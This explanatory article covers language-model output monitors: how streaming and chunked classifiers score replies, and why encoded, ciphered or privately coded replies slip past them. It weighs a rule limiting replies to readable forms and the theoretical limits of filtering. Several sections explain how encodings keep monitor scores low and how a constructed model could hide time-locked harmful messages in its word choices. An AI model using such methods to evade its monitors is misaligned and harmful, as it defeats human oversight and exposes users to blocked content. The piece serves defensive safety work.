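# Requiring language model replies to be in a form that safety monitors can read

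## Output monitors and why replies must be readable to them

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, basing each piece on all the text before it. Companies offer these models to the public as chat assistants, coding tools and services that other software can call. Developers train the models to refuse requests for dangerous help, but the training fails often enough that many operators also run an output monitor, a second system that reads the model's reply and can block it. Many papers call this system an output classifier.

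An output monitor can only assess replies it can read. A capable model can write in dozens of languages and in common text encodings, but its monitor is usually a smaller, cheaper program that may handle fewer of them. A user can therefore receive a reply that the monitor couldn't read. One remedy is to improve the monitor. Another is to require the model to reply in the user's language, without ciphers or encodings.

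### How a guarded deployment works

Before the model answers a user's request, the operator may check the request, usually with a classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories. Developers train a classifier on many examples of each category. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a misinformation classifier, which developers would train on articles from reliable outlets and on less credible material. Safety monitors usually have just two categories, harmful and harmless.

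If the request passes, the model starts to write its reply in tokens, the units into which the software divides text. A short, common word is often one token, while a long or rare word is often several. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic, and found that replies averaged about 607 tokens. The output monitor also receives the reply's tokens and uses them to score how likely the reply is to be harmful. If the score passes the operator's threshold at any point, the software stops the reply. Otherwise, the model finishes it.

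The order of events varies slightly between systems. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes its own streaming monitor, which receives the request at the same time as the model does. The surrounding software uses the monitor's label to decide whether to end the conversation. If the conversation continues, the monitor receives each token of the reply as soon as the model generates it and labels it safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

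Checking only the request is simpler than also checking the reply, but it can miss harmful replies. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about a pesticide's toxicity whose answer drifts, several paragraphs in, into a synthesis route. Models also process text that the user didn't write, such as web pages and the output of other programs, and an instruction hidden there can make the reply to an innocent request harmful. Lenin and Sangameswaran work for a company that builds monitors, so the paper's claim that most production deployments now have one monitor for requests and another for replies deserves some caution, but the argument for checking replies does not depend on it.

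Operators also have to choose when the monitor reads the reply. A monitor that waits for the finished reply has the whole context, but if the text is shown as it is generated, the user has already read it by then. Holding the text back until the check is complete avoids this but makes the user wait. A streaming monitor scores the reply while the model is still writing, using only the text written so far. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which the monitor checks sentence by sentence and the user sees only sentences that have passed.

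When a monitor stops a reply partway through, the user keeps the text already shown. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 replies to jailbreaks, which are requests built to get round a model's safeguards. In 117 cases (1.17%), another language model judged that the text a user would have seen before the stop was already harmful. Software errors can also delay the stop. During a public test of an earlier version, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens, about a fifth of an average Claude.ai reply, after the monitor had flagged the reply.

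The monitor only produces a signal, and the operator's software acts on it. Lenin and colleagues write that the software can stop the reply, replace the rest with something safe, or let the reply finish but send it to a reviewer. *PGuard* (2026), which covers a monitor for models that handle images as well as text, adds the option of steering what the model writes next. It also sets separate thresholds for requests and replies.

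According to Anthropic's programming guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a stopped reply breaks off and carries the stop reason "refusal" but still technically counts as a success, so an operator who watches only error rates will miss it. A refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text, and a request that fails the input checks produces an error. Anyone who wants to know how often a monitor or a rule blocks people has to count these events separately.

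### Recall and false positives

A monitor can pass a harmful reply, and it can stop a harmless one. Recall is the share of harmful replies that the monitor catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it blocks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model writes 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Monitor stops the reply | Monitor passes the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
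| Harmful replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%, and the false positive rate is 99 / (99 + 9,801) = 1%. Google's teaching material for programmers gives the same formulas and warns that overall accuracy can mislead when one category is rare. In this example, a monitor that passed every reply would be right 99% of the time but catch no harmful replies. Because harm is rare, more than half of the stopped replies (99 of 189) were harmless, even though the monitor blocks only 1% of harmless replies.

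Lowering the threshold tends to make the monitor catch more harmful replies but also block more harmless ones. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside testers was so cautious that it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for commercial use. A later version raised the share of conversations refused by only 0.38 percentage points, though the threshold was not the only change. The team had also trained it on a much wider range of harmless examples and limited it to chemical weapons. To set the thresholds, they first fixed limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most half a percentage point on one public collection of longer conversations, and then chose the thresholds with the highest recall within those limits. For the successor system, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a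 month of traffic.

Both rates depend on the text the monitor receives. The classifiers behind the 0.38-point figure wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general test of knowledge and 26% of those in a much harder, specialist one. Recall can vary just as sharply with the form of the text. If 5 of the 100 harmful replies in the table were encoded and the monitor missed all 5, its recall would be zero on encoded replies and about 95% on the others. The overall figure of 90% would not show this difference.

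### Four kinds of unreadable reply

A reply that nobody has disguised can still be unreadable to a monitor if it is in a language the monitor had little training in. Microsoft says it trained and tested Azure OpenAI's text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages, and warns customers that quality in others "might vary". A filter can be too lenient or too strict depending on the language. BlueDot Impact mentions that users have got harmful requests past filters by switching languages, and cites a study in which a tool for scoring online comments was more likely to classify text as toxic when it was in German.

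An encoding rewrites text by a public, reversible method that needs no secret, so anyone with a decoder can recover the original. Base64, perhaps the best known, lets programmers send files through channels that accept only text. For plain English, it takes three characters at a time as 24 binary digits, splits them into four groups of six, and writes one of 64 printable characters for each group. "Mee" becomes `TWVl`, and "Meet at noon" becomes `TWVldCBhdCBub29u`.

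Reading a cipher requires a key, or a convention, for reversing it. For example, shifting every letter three places along the alphabet turns "Meet at noon" into `Phhw dw qrrq`, and the key is the number three. Anyone can break a cipher this weak by trying all 25 shifts, so in practice it differs little from an encoding. The difference matters when the monitor doesn't see the key, as when the user and the model agreed on the convention earlier in the conversation and the monitor sees only the reply.

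Finally, plain words can carry an agreed private meaning. Two friends may decide that "the kettle is on" means "meet at noon". A monitor can easily read the sentence, but will take it as a remark about a kettle. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, point out that some disguised replies make no sense without the request, whereas a reader can understand Base64 from the reply alone. Replies that use private meanings need the request, as do those in many ciphers.

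For this reason the team built an exchange classifier, a monitor that reads the reply together with the user's request. The older arrangement used separate monitors for the request and the reply. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier over 226,000 queries and 13 in the older arrangement over 695,000, so the new rate was less than half the old one. A rate based on two cases is uncertain, and the two arrangements guarded different models, but one would expect the exchange classifier to do better, because the request often contains the convention that a monitor reading only the reply would lack.

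### The format rule

A format rule is a rule about the form of a reply, meaning its language, script or encoding, whatever the reply says. The version that matters here has two parts:

1. The model gives no reply, and no part of a reply, in a cipher or an encoding.
2. The model replies in no language other than the user's.

The format rule is a fallback, a simpler and cruder rule that an operator applies while the monitor cannot judge content reliably. The monitor is meant to judge whether a reply is harmful, but its judgment is worth little if it cannot read the reply. The format rule requires only a check of whether the reply can be read, which is easier. A program can establish that `TWVldCBhdCBub29u` is not an English sentence without working out what it means. Sharma and colleagues had already applied a similar rule when they instructed one of their classifiers to flag any reply in a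 cipher, regardless of its content.

Whether a reply is in a form the monitor can read is easier to decide than whether it is harmful, but the answer is only loosely connected with harm. "Meet at noon" in Base64 breaks the rule, while instructions for a weapon in plain English, given to an English speaker, comply with it. The rule restricts replies to forms in which the monitor has a fair chance of detecting harm, and the monitor must still judge the content. An operator who adopted the rule but switched off the monitor would therefore gain nothing.

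The rule also does not try to decode replies. Decoding is often possible, and the same team had a language model turn disguised replies into plain English before grading the results of their automated tests. But a system that decodes replies is a better monitor, and a fallback rule is useful when the operator does not yet have such a system or cannot afford to run it on every reply.

The language part of the rule assumes that the monitor reads the user's language well. A Finnish reply to a Finnish user follows the rule, but Finnish is not among the eight languages on Microsoft's list. The assumption holds only where the operator has tested the monitor in the languages its users speak. Neither part of the rule catches private meanings, because their form is ordinary.

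The invented figures in the table give a rough idea of how the rule affects harmless replies. If 200 of the harmless replies that passed also contain Base64, mostly because programmers needed sample data, the rule stops them along with the 5 encoded harmful replies. Recall rises from 90% to 95%, and the false positive rate rises from 1% to about 3%. Whether stopping 5 harmful replies justifies blocking 200 harmless ones depends on what the 5 contain. An operator worried about chemical weapons might readily accept that tradeoff, but it would be foolish for an operator worried about bad language to do so.

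## Why encoded text defeats a monitor that reads as the reply is written

The worked figures for the format rule assumed that the monitor missed every encoded reply. Real monitors can miss them for several reasons, some much easier to fix than others. An operator who can fix the ones that affect their monitor may not need the rule. Most of these reasons come from how a streaming monitor calculates its score.

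### Scoring a reply before it is finished

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described an output classifier that later designers of streaming monitors have either adapted or argued against. The classifier is a language model with a value head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state after each token into a single number, z. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts this raw score into a probability. A score of −4 becomes about 2%, 0 becomes 50% and +4 becomes about 98%.

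The probability refers to the whole reply, including the part that the model has not written yet. Each training example carries one label, y, which is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. During training the classifier makes an estimate pₜ after every token t, and the training procedure compares all of these estimates with the same label:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

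The next-token loss, weighted by λ, measures how well the classifier still predicts text. Including it keeps the classifier from adapting too narrowly to its examples. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) for a harmful reply and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. For a harmful reply, an estimate p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training reduces the total loss, which raises the estimates for harmful replies from the first token onwards.

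In use, one high estimate is enough to end a reply, and no later token can then show that the alarm was false. The outcome therefore depends on the highest score so far, and the team changed the training to match. They replaced the estimate at each token with the cumulative maximum:

pₜ = max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

This improved performance but could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then contributes to learning. The team therefore started with the plain estimates and shifted gradually to the maximum, using (1 − ω) × σ(zₜ) + ω × max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ)), where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

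The software stops a reply before the encoding begins if the reply opens with a plain sentence that scores above the threshold. But if the plain parts look innocent and the encoded tokens all score low, the maximum score stays low however long the reply becomes.

### Smoothing the scores

When a single high score can end a reply, stray high scores are expensive. In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this for an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal states of the model that is writing the reply. During training they averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token could no longer flag a reply by itself. In use they switched to a running average, which is more convenient because the software has to store only one number:

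new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × new raw score

The weight a determines how quickly the average reacts.

They also changed the loss. Suppose that two training replies share a harmless opening, and that one then turns harmful while the other doesn't. The 2025 loss, before the move to the maximum, rewards a score near 1 throughout the first reply and near 0 throughout the second. The best compromise for the shared opening is 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token a weight that depends on its smoothed score sₜ:

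wₜ = exp(sₜ / τ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ / τ)

This formula is a softmax. The sum in the denominator runs over all the scored tokens u in the reply, and the temperature τ, set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. If a reply has three smoothed scores of −4 and one of +4, the last receives 99.9% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening of a harmful reply as harmless with almost no increase in its training loss. Under the same weighting, one confident false alarm in a harmless reply increases the loss sharply, which is appropriate when one alarm ends the reply.

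Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. The weighted loss also worked better than the cumulative maximum, with or without the gradual shift.

However, the weighting may make it harder for the probe to learn from encoded text. Suppose a harmful training reply contains a plain sentence whose tokens score +2 and an encoded passage whose tokens score −1. Each plain token then has about 20 times the weight of an encoded one (e³ ≈ 20), so the probe learns mainly from the plain sentence.

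### A worked example

In this example with invented scores, a monitor keeps a running average that gives each new score a weight of 0.1, and it stops the reply when the average rises above zero. The average is at −4 when a harmless reply turns harmful. If the harmful content is in plain English, the raw scores jump to +4. If it is encoded, they rise only to −1, perhaps because encoded text was slightly more common among the harmful training examples. They stay at −1 because the monitor can't extract anything else from the text, so the average never rises above zero and the reply continues.

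| Tokens since the change | Average, plain English | Average, encoded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| 1 | −3.20 | −3.70 |
| 3 | −1.83 | −3.19 |
| 5 | −0.72 | −2.77 |
| 6 | −0.25 | −2.59 |
| 7 | +0.17 | −2.43 |
| 20 | stopped | −1.36 |
| 50 | stopped | −1.02 |

After n tokens the plain-English average is 4 − 8 × 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds zero at n = 7. Smoothing therefore means the monitor needs seven tokens, perhaps five English words, to stop the reply, but it also prevents a single stray token from stopping the reply unless that token's raw score is above 36.

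After n tokens, the encoded average is −1 − 3 × 0.9ⁿ. It rises towards −1 but never passes it, however long the reply runs, because a running average that starts below the raw scores cannot overtake them. The operator could lower the threshold to −1.2, which would stop the encoded reply after 26 tokens. But this would in effect create an erratic format rule, because the monitor would also stop harmless Base64 that scored −1 and any plain text that scored as high.

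All this depends on encoded tokens keeping the raw score low. That is less certain for an activation probe than for a monitor that reads only text, because the model writing the reply may represent the plain meaning internally while it produces the encoded text.

### Why the scores stay low

A monitor learns from examples, and few of them may be in any given encoding. Developers can add more. Sharma and colleagues rewrote their training data using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaking techniques, and found that recall at a fixed false positive rate generally rose as they used more kinds of rewriting. But this approach covers one encoding at a time, and people can invent new encodings or combine existing ones. Ten encodings give 90 ordered pairs of different encodings.

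Encoded text also lacks the regularities that make language easy to learn. In plain English the word "noon" looks the same wherever it occurs. In Base64 its encoding depends on where in a group of three characters the word begins. On its own, "noon" becomes `bm9vbg==`, but with a space in front it becomes `IG5vb24=`. "Meet at noon" becomes `TWVldCBhdCBub29u`, where the final `b29u` encodes only "oon". The software then splits these strings into tokens that may not line up with the groups. A model can learn to read such text with enough practice, but a monitor small enough to run on every reply probably has less capacity to do so. Larger classifiers did catch more in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, though these did not measure results on encoded text separately.

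Monitors that read a reply in chunks have a further problem with Base64. A decoder reads four characters at a time and must start at the beginning of a group. If a chunk begins at the fifth character of `TWVldCBhdCBub29u`, the rest decodes correctly to "t at noon". If it begins at the second, the decoder produces `YY]` and then mostly unprintable characters. Chunks end where tokens end, which is often partway through a group, so a decoder that starts at a chunk's first character will often start in the wrong place. This is the easiest of the failures to fix, because a program can try all four starting points and keep the one that yields readable text. A monitor that sees the reply from its beginning avoids the problem.

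A decoder can't recover the meaning of a reply if that meaning depends on something outside the reply. The output classifier of 2025 saw only the reply, so Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier that checks requests to block attempts to set up coded communication. That works only if the attempt is recognisable in the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that a harmful request scattered in pieces through other text often became detectable only once the model started to reply and put the pieces together. Their exchange classifier can catch such requests because it sees both the request and the reply.

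A streaming monitor also has very little time. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports that several streaming monitors took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The paper's ratios imply that the smaller of two models in the comparison wrote a token about every 10 milliseconds and the larger one about every 100. A monitor that takes longer than the model takes to write a token delays the reply or falls behind it. The value head is fast partly because it produces no text and reuses its earlier calculations, but without producing text it can't write out a decoded version and read that instead. One of the alternatives that Sharma and colleagues tested reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, producing about 250 tokens per reply on average. At 10 to 100 milliseconds a token, that takes between 2.5 and 25 seconds. The delay hardly matters for standard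 Base64, which an ordinary program can decode almost instantly, but it does matter for ciphers that only a language model can work out.

Disguising a reply can also make it less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. An encoded harmful reply that passes the monitor may therefore contain more mistakes than the same reply in English. But operators shouldn't rely on this, because the two attacks' effects on accuracy differed so much.

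### How early monitors stop harmful text

Most published results on timing come from text that the monitor could read. The exception is a test by Sharma and colleagues, in which 1.17% of attempts had already yielded harmful text when the monitor stopped the reply. The attacks included ciphers and translations, but the team gave no separate figure for them.

The percentage is based on 10,000 attempts, including some that the request classifier had blocked, where the timing of the output monitor made no difference. It would be higher as a share of the replies that the output monitor alone had to stop. It also doesn't count the replies that neither classifier stopped, which made up 3.3% of the attempts, or about 330. An encoded reply that the monitor cannot read is more likely to be among those 330 than among the 117 late stops, because its score never crosses the threshold.

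The fault that let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the alarm was in the software around the classifier, and it would have released plain and encoded text alike. It occurred during a public test in which participants tried encodings among many other methods, and it accounted for the only submission that had at first looked like a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every harmful question. Cunningham and colleagues ran into such faults again and recommend testing the complete system, since even a perfect classifier is useless if the software around it fails to act.

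*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how soon a monitor can stop a reply written in plain language. One monitor with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), trained only on complete replies, flagged about 7% of harmless replies when it read them whole, but 37% when it had to judge the same replies token by token. The paper's own Streaming Content Monitor, which is the same size, was trained on labels for individual words as well as whole replies. It flagged about 2% of harmless replies and caught 97% of harmful ones.

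The monitor caught harmful replies early, after 18% of the tokens on average, and stopped more than 80% of them within the first 30%. The harmful replies in the dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Early stops were fairly easy on this data because about a third of the words in those replies were labelled harmful, and these words were spread almost evenly from start to finish. The monitor stops a reply once it has flagged k tokens, a number the operator chooses. Raising k towards 10 increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98% but lowered the share of harmful replies caught from about 99% to 91%.

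Li and colleagues do not mention encoded replies in their description of the dataset, and their labelling method would not suit such replies. A language model first marked harmful sentences, and software then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. A Base64 string has no nouns or verbs for the software to find. The trained monitor also detected turns in an argument, such as a "However" between a disclaimer and a set of instructions, and encoding hides those too.

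StreamGuard, the monitor that Kavumba and colleagues presented in April 2026, predicts how harmful a reply is likely to become. To build its training data, the team cut replies off at many points and had four language models each write four continuations from every point. Another monitor scored the 16 continuations for harmfulness, and the average became the target for that point. A neutral opening that usually leads to harmless text gets a low target even if the original reply turned harmful, while an opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high one before any instruction has appeared.

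They tested it on 813 harmful replies in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. The largest version stopped 92.6% of the replies by the end of that sentence and another 2.5% after it, and missed 4.9%. Even when it stopped a reply by the end of the marked sentence, a user could have read the whole sentence. The comparable monitor from the Qwen3Guard family missed 7.9%. When the team used the most harmful of the 16 continuations as the target instead of the average, misses fell to 3.8%, but the rate of false alarms on harmless replies that sound dangerous rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

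Kavumba and colleagues don't describe any encoded replies among the 813 either. Forecasting could in principle help with them, because StreamGuard reads the user's request together with the reply and so might give a high score at the last plain word before an encoded passage begins. This would work only if the monitor that scored the continuations could detect harm in encoded ones. Otherwise, it would have given them low scores, and StreamGuard would have learned to score encoded text as safe.

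### Checking text before the user sees it

Many products check the reply in chunks, as a compromise between stopping it late and making the user wait. One example is NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA that connects monitors to language models. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, each chunk is 200 tokens long by default, and the monitor also receives the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. The second check therefore leaves out the first 150 tokens, whereas a monitor that scores every prefix always receives the reply from its start.

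NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay, but the monitor may miss a violation that spans two chunks.

By default, the toolkit shows each chunk to the user before the monitor checks it, so an alarm comes too late to keep that chunk from the user. To have the monitor check first, an operator has to set "stream_first" to false. NVIDIA's example of a cautious configuration does this and also increases the chunk size to 300 tokens.

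Checking each chunk before displaying it delays the start of the reply, because nothing appears until the model has filled the first chunk and the monitor has passed it. At the speeds implied by Kavumba and colleagues' measurements, generating 200 tokens takes about 2 seconds on the smaller model and 20 on the larger, plus the time for the check. Those speeds depend on the hardware, so an operator should measure the delay on its own system. A chunk of 50 tokens would cut the wait to a quarter, but the monitor would have much less text to check.

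By default, two large cloud services check text before sending it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) explains that Bedrock's default "synchronous" mode buffers one or more chunks and applies the operator's policies before sending them on. AWS also offers an asynchronous mode. Azure OpenAI likewise buffers text by default and returns it in chunks, while Microsoft's Asynchronous Filter option removes the buffer and the resulting delay.

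The delay is noticeable enough that people look for ways around it. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that replies came at "lightning speed" after a switch to the asynchronous filter. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, suggests the same fix for text that arrives slowly and in big chunks. Neither source gives a measured delay. A developer who switches filters to fix a slow interface also changes when the safety check happens, and whoever is responsible for safety may not know.

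A buffer gives a monitor more time, but a monitor that can't read Base64 will pass a chunk of it just as it would have passed it token by token. However, while the software holds the chunk, an ordinary program can look for common encodings, decode what it finds and give the monitor the plain text.

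## What a rule about format can and cannot guarantee

Decoding more kinds of text narrows the gap between what a model can write and what its monitor can read, but several theoretical results show that the gap can't close completely. These results also help explain the appeal of a rule about form. A program can check some features of a text's form with certainty, though they are not quite the features an operator cares about.

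### When the reader has a key that the monitor lacks

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes semantic rules from syntactic ones. A semantic rule concerns what a text means, for example that it must not explain how to commit tax fraud. A syntactic rule concerns the string of characters, for example that it must not contain any word from a list of slurs. The team revised the argument for a machine-learning conference as *Position* (2024).

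The main result rests on a definition of invariance. Let g be a reversible transformation that pairs every possible string with exactly one string, and let g⁻¹ be the inverse that recovers the original. A semantic rule is invariant if, whenever it forbids a reply x, it also forbids g(x) for a user who knows g⁻¹. This is hard to dispute, since an operator that must not give someone a text in English must also not give them the same text in Base64 if they have a decoder.

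Glukhov and colleagues also assume that the model can carry out any transformation the user describes, and that the monitor sees only the reply and doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse. They prove that under these conditions, an invariant rule must permit either every reply up to the model's maximum length or none.

For the proof, suppose a rule permits "The kettle is on" and forbids "Meet at noon". One reversible transformation swaps these two sentences and leaves every other string alone. A user who knows about the swap will read "The kettle is on" as the forbidden message. The monitor cannot rule out that the user knows about it, so the rule must also forbid "The kettle is on", which contradicts the assumption that the rule permits it. The same argument works for any permitted reply and any forbidden one.

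In the theorem, "cannot rule out" refers to a strict standard under which a monitor must forbid any reply that could carry a forbidden meaning for some user. Every sentence is suspect by that standard. A monitor that only estimates how likely a harmful meaning is can still be useful, though it will make mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the worst case and that this result does not cover monitors that also see the request, which include exchange classifiers.

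The assumption about the model's abilities also went beyond what GPT-4-turbo showed in the team's own test. The model wrote fairly legibly in one well-known letter-shift cipher but produced nonsense in a close variant. Models have improved a great deal since that test, so an operator should not count on such failures.

A more lasting obstacle is that a swap works only for sentences chosen in advance. Glukhov and colleagues point out that users typically don't know which replies the operator permits, and so would rely on a transformation that works on any text. Familiar transformations, such as Base64 and letter shifts, produce text that looks nothing like ordinary language. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a format rule. The rule can't stop every disguise, but it stops the ones that are easiest to apply to a long answer the user has never seen.

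### Decidable and undecidable policies

A monitor can also fail when nobody is hiding anything. In the preprint technical report *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask when a perfect monitor is possible. They define a policy as a set of forbidden replies, and a guard as a program that receives a request and a reply and always answers "block" or "pass" after a finite time. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden reply, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a guard that blocks everything is sound.

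A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for any string and in a finite number of steps, whether the policy forbids it. "No reply may contain the letter q" is decidable, but "No reply may be a program that would ever delete a file" is not. A program might run some calculation and delete a file when the calculation ends. Determining whether it will delete the file requires knowing whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to almost any question about what programs do, and Glukhov and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023.

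Theorem 1 of Amer and colleagues concerns a model that can produce every finite string:

1. An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.
2. If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong answer on infinitely many replies, and every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

For the first part, if an algorithm decides the policy, a guard can run it and block whatever it finds to be forbidden. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, an algorithm can use it to decide whether any string w is forbidden. The algorithm runs the model on all combinations of request and random seed, in a fixed order, until the model produces w. This search must end because the model can produce every string. The algorithm then gives the guard w and the request that led to it, and the guard answers correctly because it is exact.

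Any guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, someone could list them in a table and have the guard check the table first. The corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. A sound guard never passes a forbidden reply, so all of its mistakes are permitted replies that it blocks.

Real models don't meet the theorem's condition, because they stop at a maximum length and so have finitely many possible replies. A table could in principle list the forbidden ones, so an exact guard exists. But the table would be impractically large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10³⁰³⁵ possible replies of 607 tokens, the average length in the Claude.ai sample. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce a correct checker for every length limit.

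A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a tiny error rate. Some finite collection of replies accounts for more than 99.9% of what a model writes in ordinary use. A guard that passes the permitted replies in that collection and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted reply less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem therefore puts no lower bound on average error, so it cannot be used to excuse a poor monitor or to show that monitors are useless.

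A monitor's average error is a poor guide when someone is trying to obtain a forbidden reply. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss. If a share α of uses comes from such people, a share σ of their attempts succeeds, and each success causes a loss of at least L, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × L. Suppose one request in 10,000 is such an attempt and 5% of attempts succeed. A million requests then yield about five forbidden replies, however rarely the monitor errs on ordinary traffic. A format rule is useful to the extent that it lowers σ, the share of attempts that succeed.

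If a reply is a program that another machine will run, the operator can monitor what the program does instead of judging its text. No guard can tell from the text of every program whether it will delete a file, but a monitor that checks each action before it happens can block every deletion and nothing else. This guarantee holds whether or not the text was encoded. It doesn't help when the reply gives dangerous information to a human reader, because delivering the text is then the harmful step, and the operator usually can't observe or stop what the reader does next.

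### Exact filters that would take too long

An algorithm that can decide whether a reply complies with a policy is of little use if it takes centuries to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that efficient filters can fail even where slow, exact ones exist. A revised version appeared at a conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

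The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open by doing a long calculation, but nobody can open much faster, even with many computers working in parallel. In the best-known version, the calculation repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. The final number is the key to the message.

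As a small example, let n be 77 and start from 2. Ten squarings modulo 77 give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings of 2 produce 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by 60, which is (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a comparable shortcut that works without them. Cryptographers widely believe that none exists, but they haven't proved it.

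The theorem on output filters applies to any language model whose replies vary enough. For each such model, there is a second model, about equally fast, whose replies are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's ordinary replies. This holds even if the filter sees the request and runs for longer than the model does. Roughly, the second model hides a locked message in word choices that would otherwise be random. A filter with enough time could unlock the message and judge the reply correctly, but no computer will finish if unlocking it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

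The theorem applies to format rules because a format check is itself an efficient filter. If a check passes nearly all of the first model's replies, it must also pass nearly all of the second model's, since otherwise it would distinguish the two models, which the theorem rules out. A stricter rule helps only if it also blocks the ordinary replies. So although the familiar general-purpose disguises look strange, not all possible ones do.

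How much this should worry an operator depends on the kind of harm the monitor is meant to prevent. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. By contrast, an expert can recognise plain-English instructions for a weapon without waiting to see the consequences.

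The second model is also an artificial construction, and the theorem does not show that any deployed model resembles it. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says the work shows that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities. But the corresponding theorem, which concerns filters on requests, establishes only that some models exist for which every such filter fails. Ball and colleagues defend the use of an artificial model by arguing that an outside filter ought to work whatever model is behind it. In the 2025 version they add that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed only theoretical. This is a good reason not to rely on filters alone with an untrusted model, but not a reason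 to prefer one kind of filter to another.

### Which format rules a program can enforce exactly

A rule that permits only certain characters is decidable, because a program can read the reply once and compare each character with a list. Amer and colleagues show that rules that ban phrases are also decidable, as are rules based on any pattern simple enough for a finite automaton, a basic machine that reads text one character at a time with a fixed amount of memory. A fast, exact guard exists for all such rules.

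However, a list of allowed English characters lets through both `TWVldCBhdCBub29u`, which contains only letters and digits, and `Phhw dw qrrq`, which contains only letters and spaces. An operator could instead require every word to be in a fixed dictionary. A program can enforce that rule exactly too, and the rule blocks both strings, but it also blocks rare surnames, names of new medicines and misspelled words.

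| Rule | Exactly enforceable? | Base64 | Shifted letters | "The kettle is on" | A harmless reply it may block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only unaccented English letters, digits, spaces and common punctuation | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes | A recipe for crème brûlée |
| Every word in a fixed dictionary | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Passes | A letter to someone with a rare surname |
| Ordinary text in the user's language | No | Probably blocks | Probably blocks | Passes | A list of chemical formulas |
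| Only replies from an approved list | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks unless listed | Almost anything |

Operators want the rule in the third row, but its problem is vagueness rather than undecidability. People disagree about whether a chess score, a line of code or a poem in dialect is ordinary English. Amer and colleagues observe that a policy becomes a well-defined set only once someone specifies it. An operator could define ordinary English as whatever a particular recogniser accepts, and enforcement would be exact by definition. But language recognisers make mistakes, particularly on short texts, and this definition would make those mistakes part of the policy.

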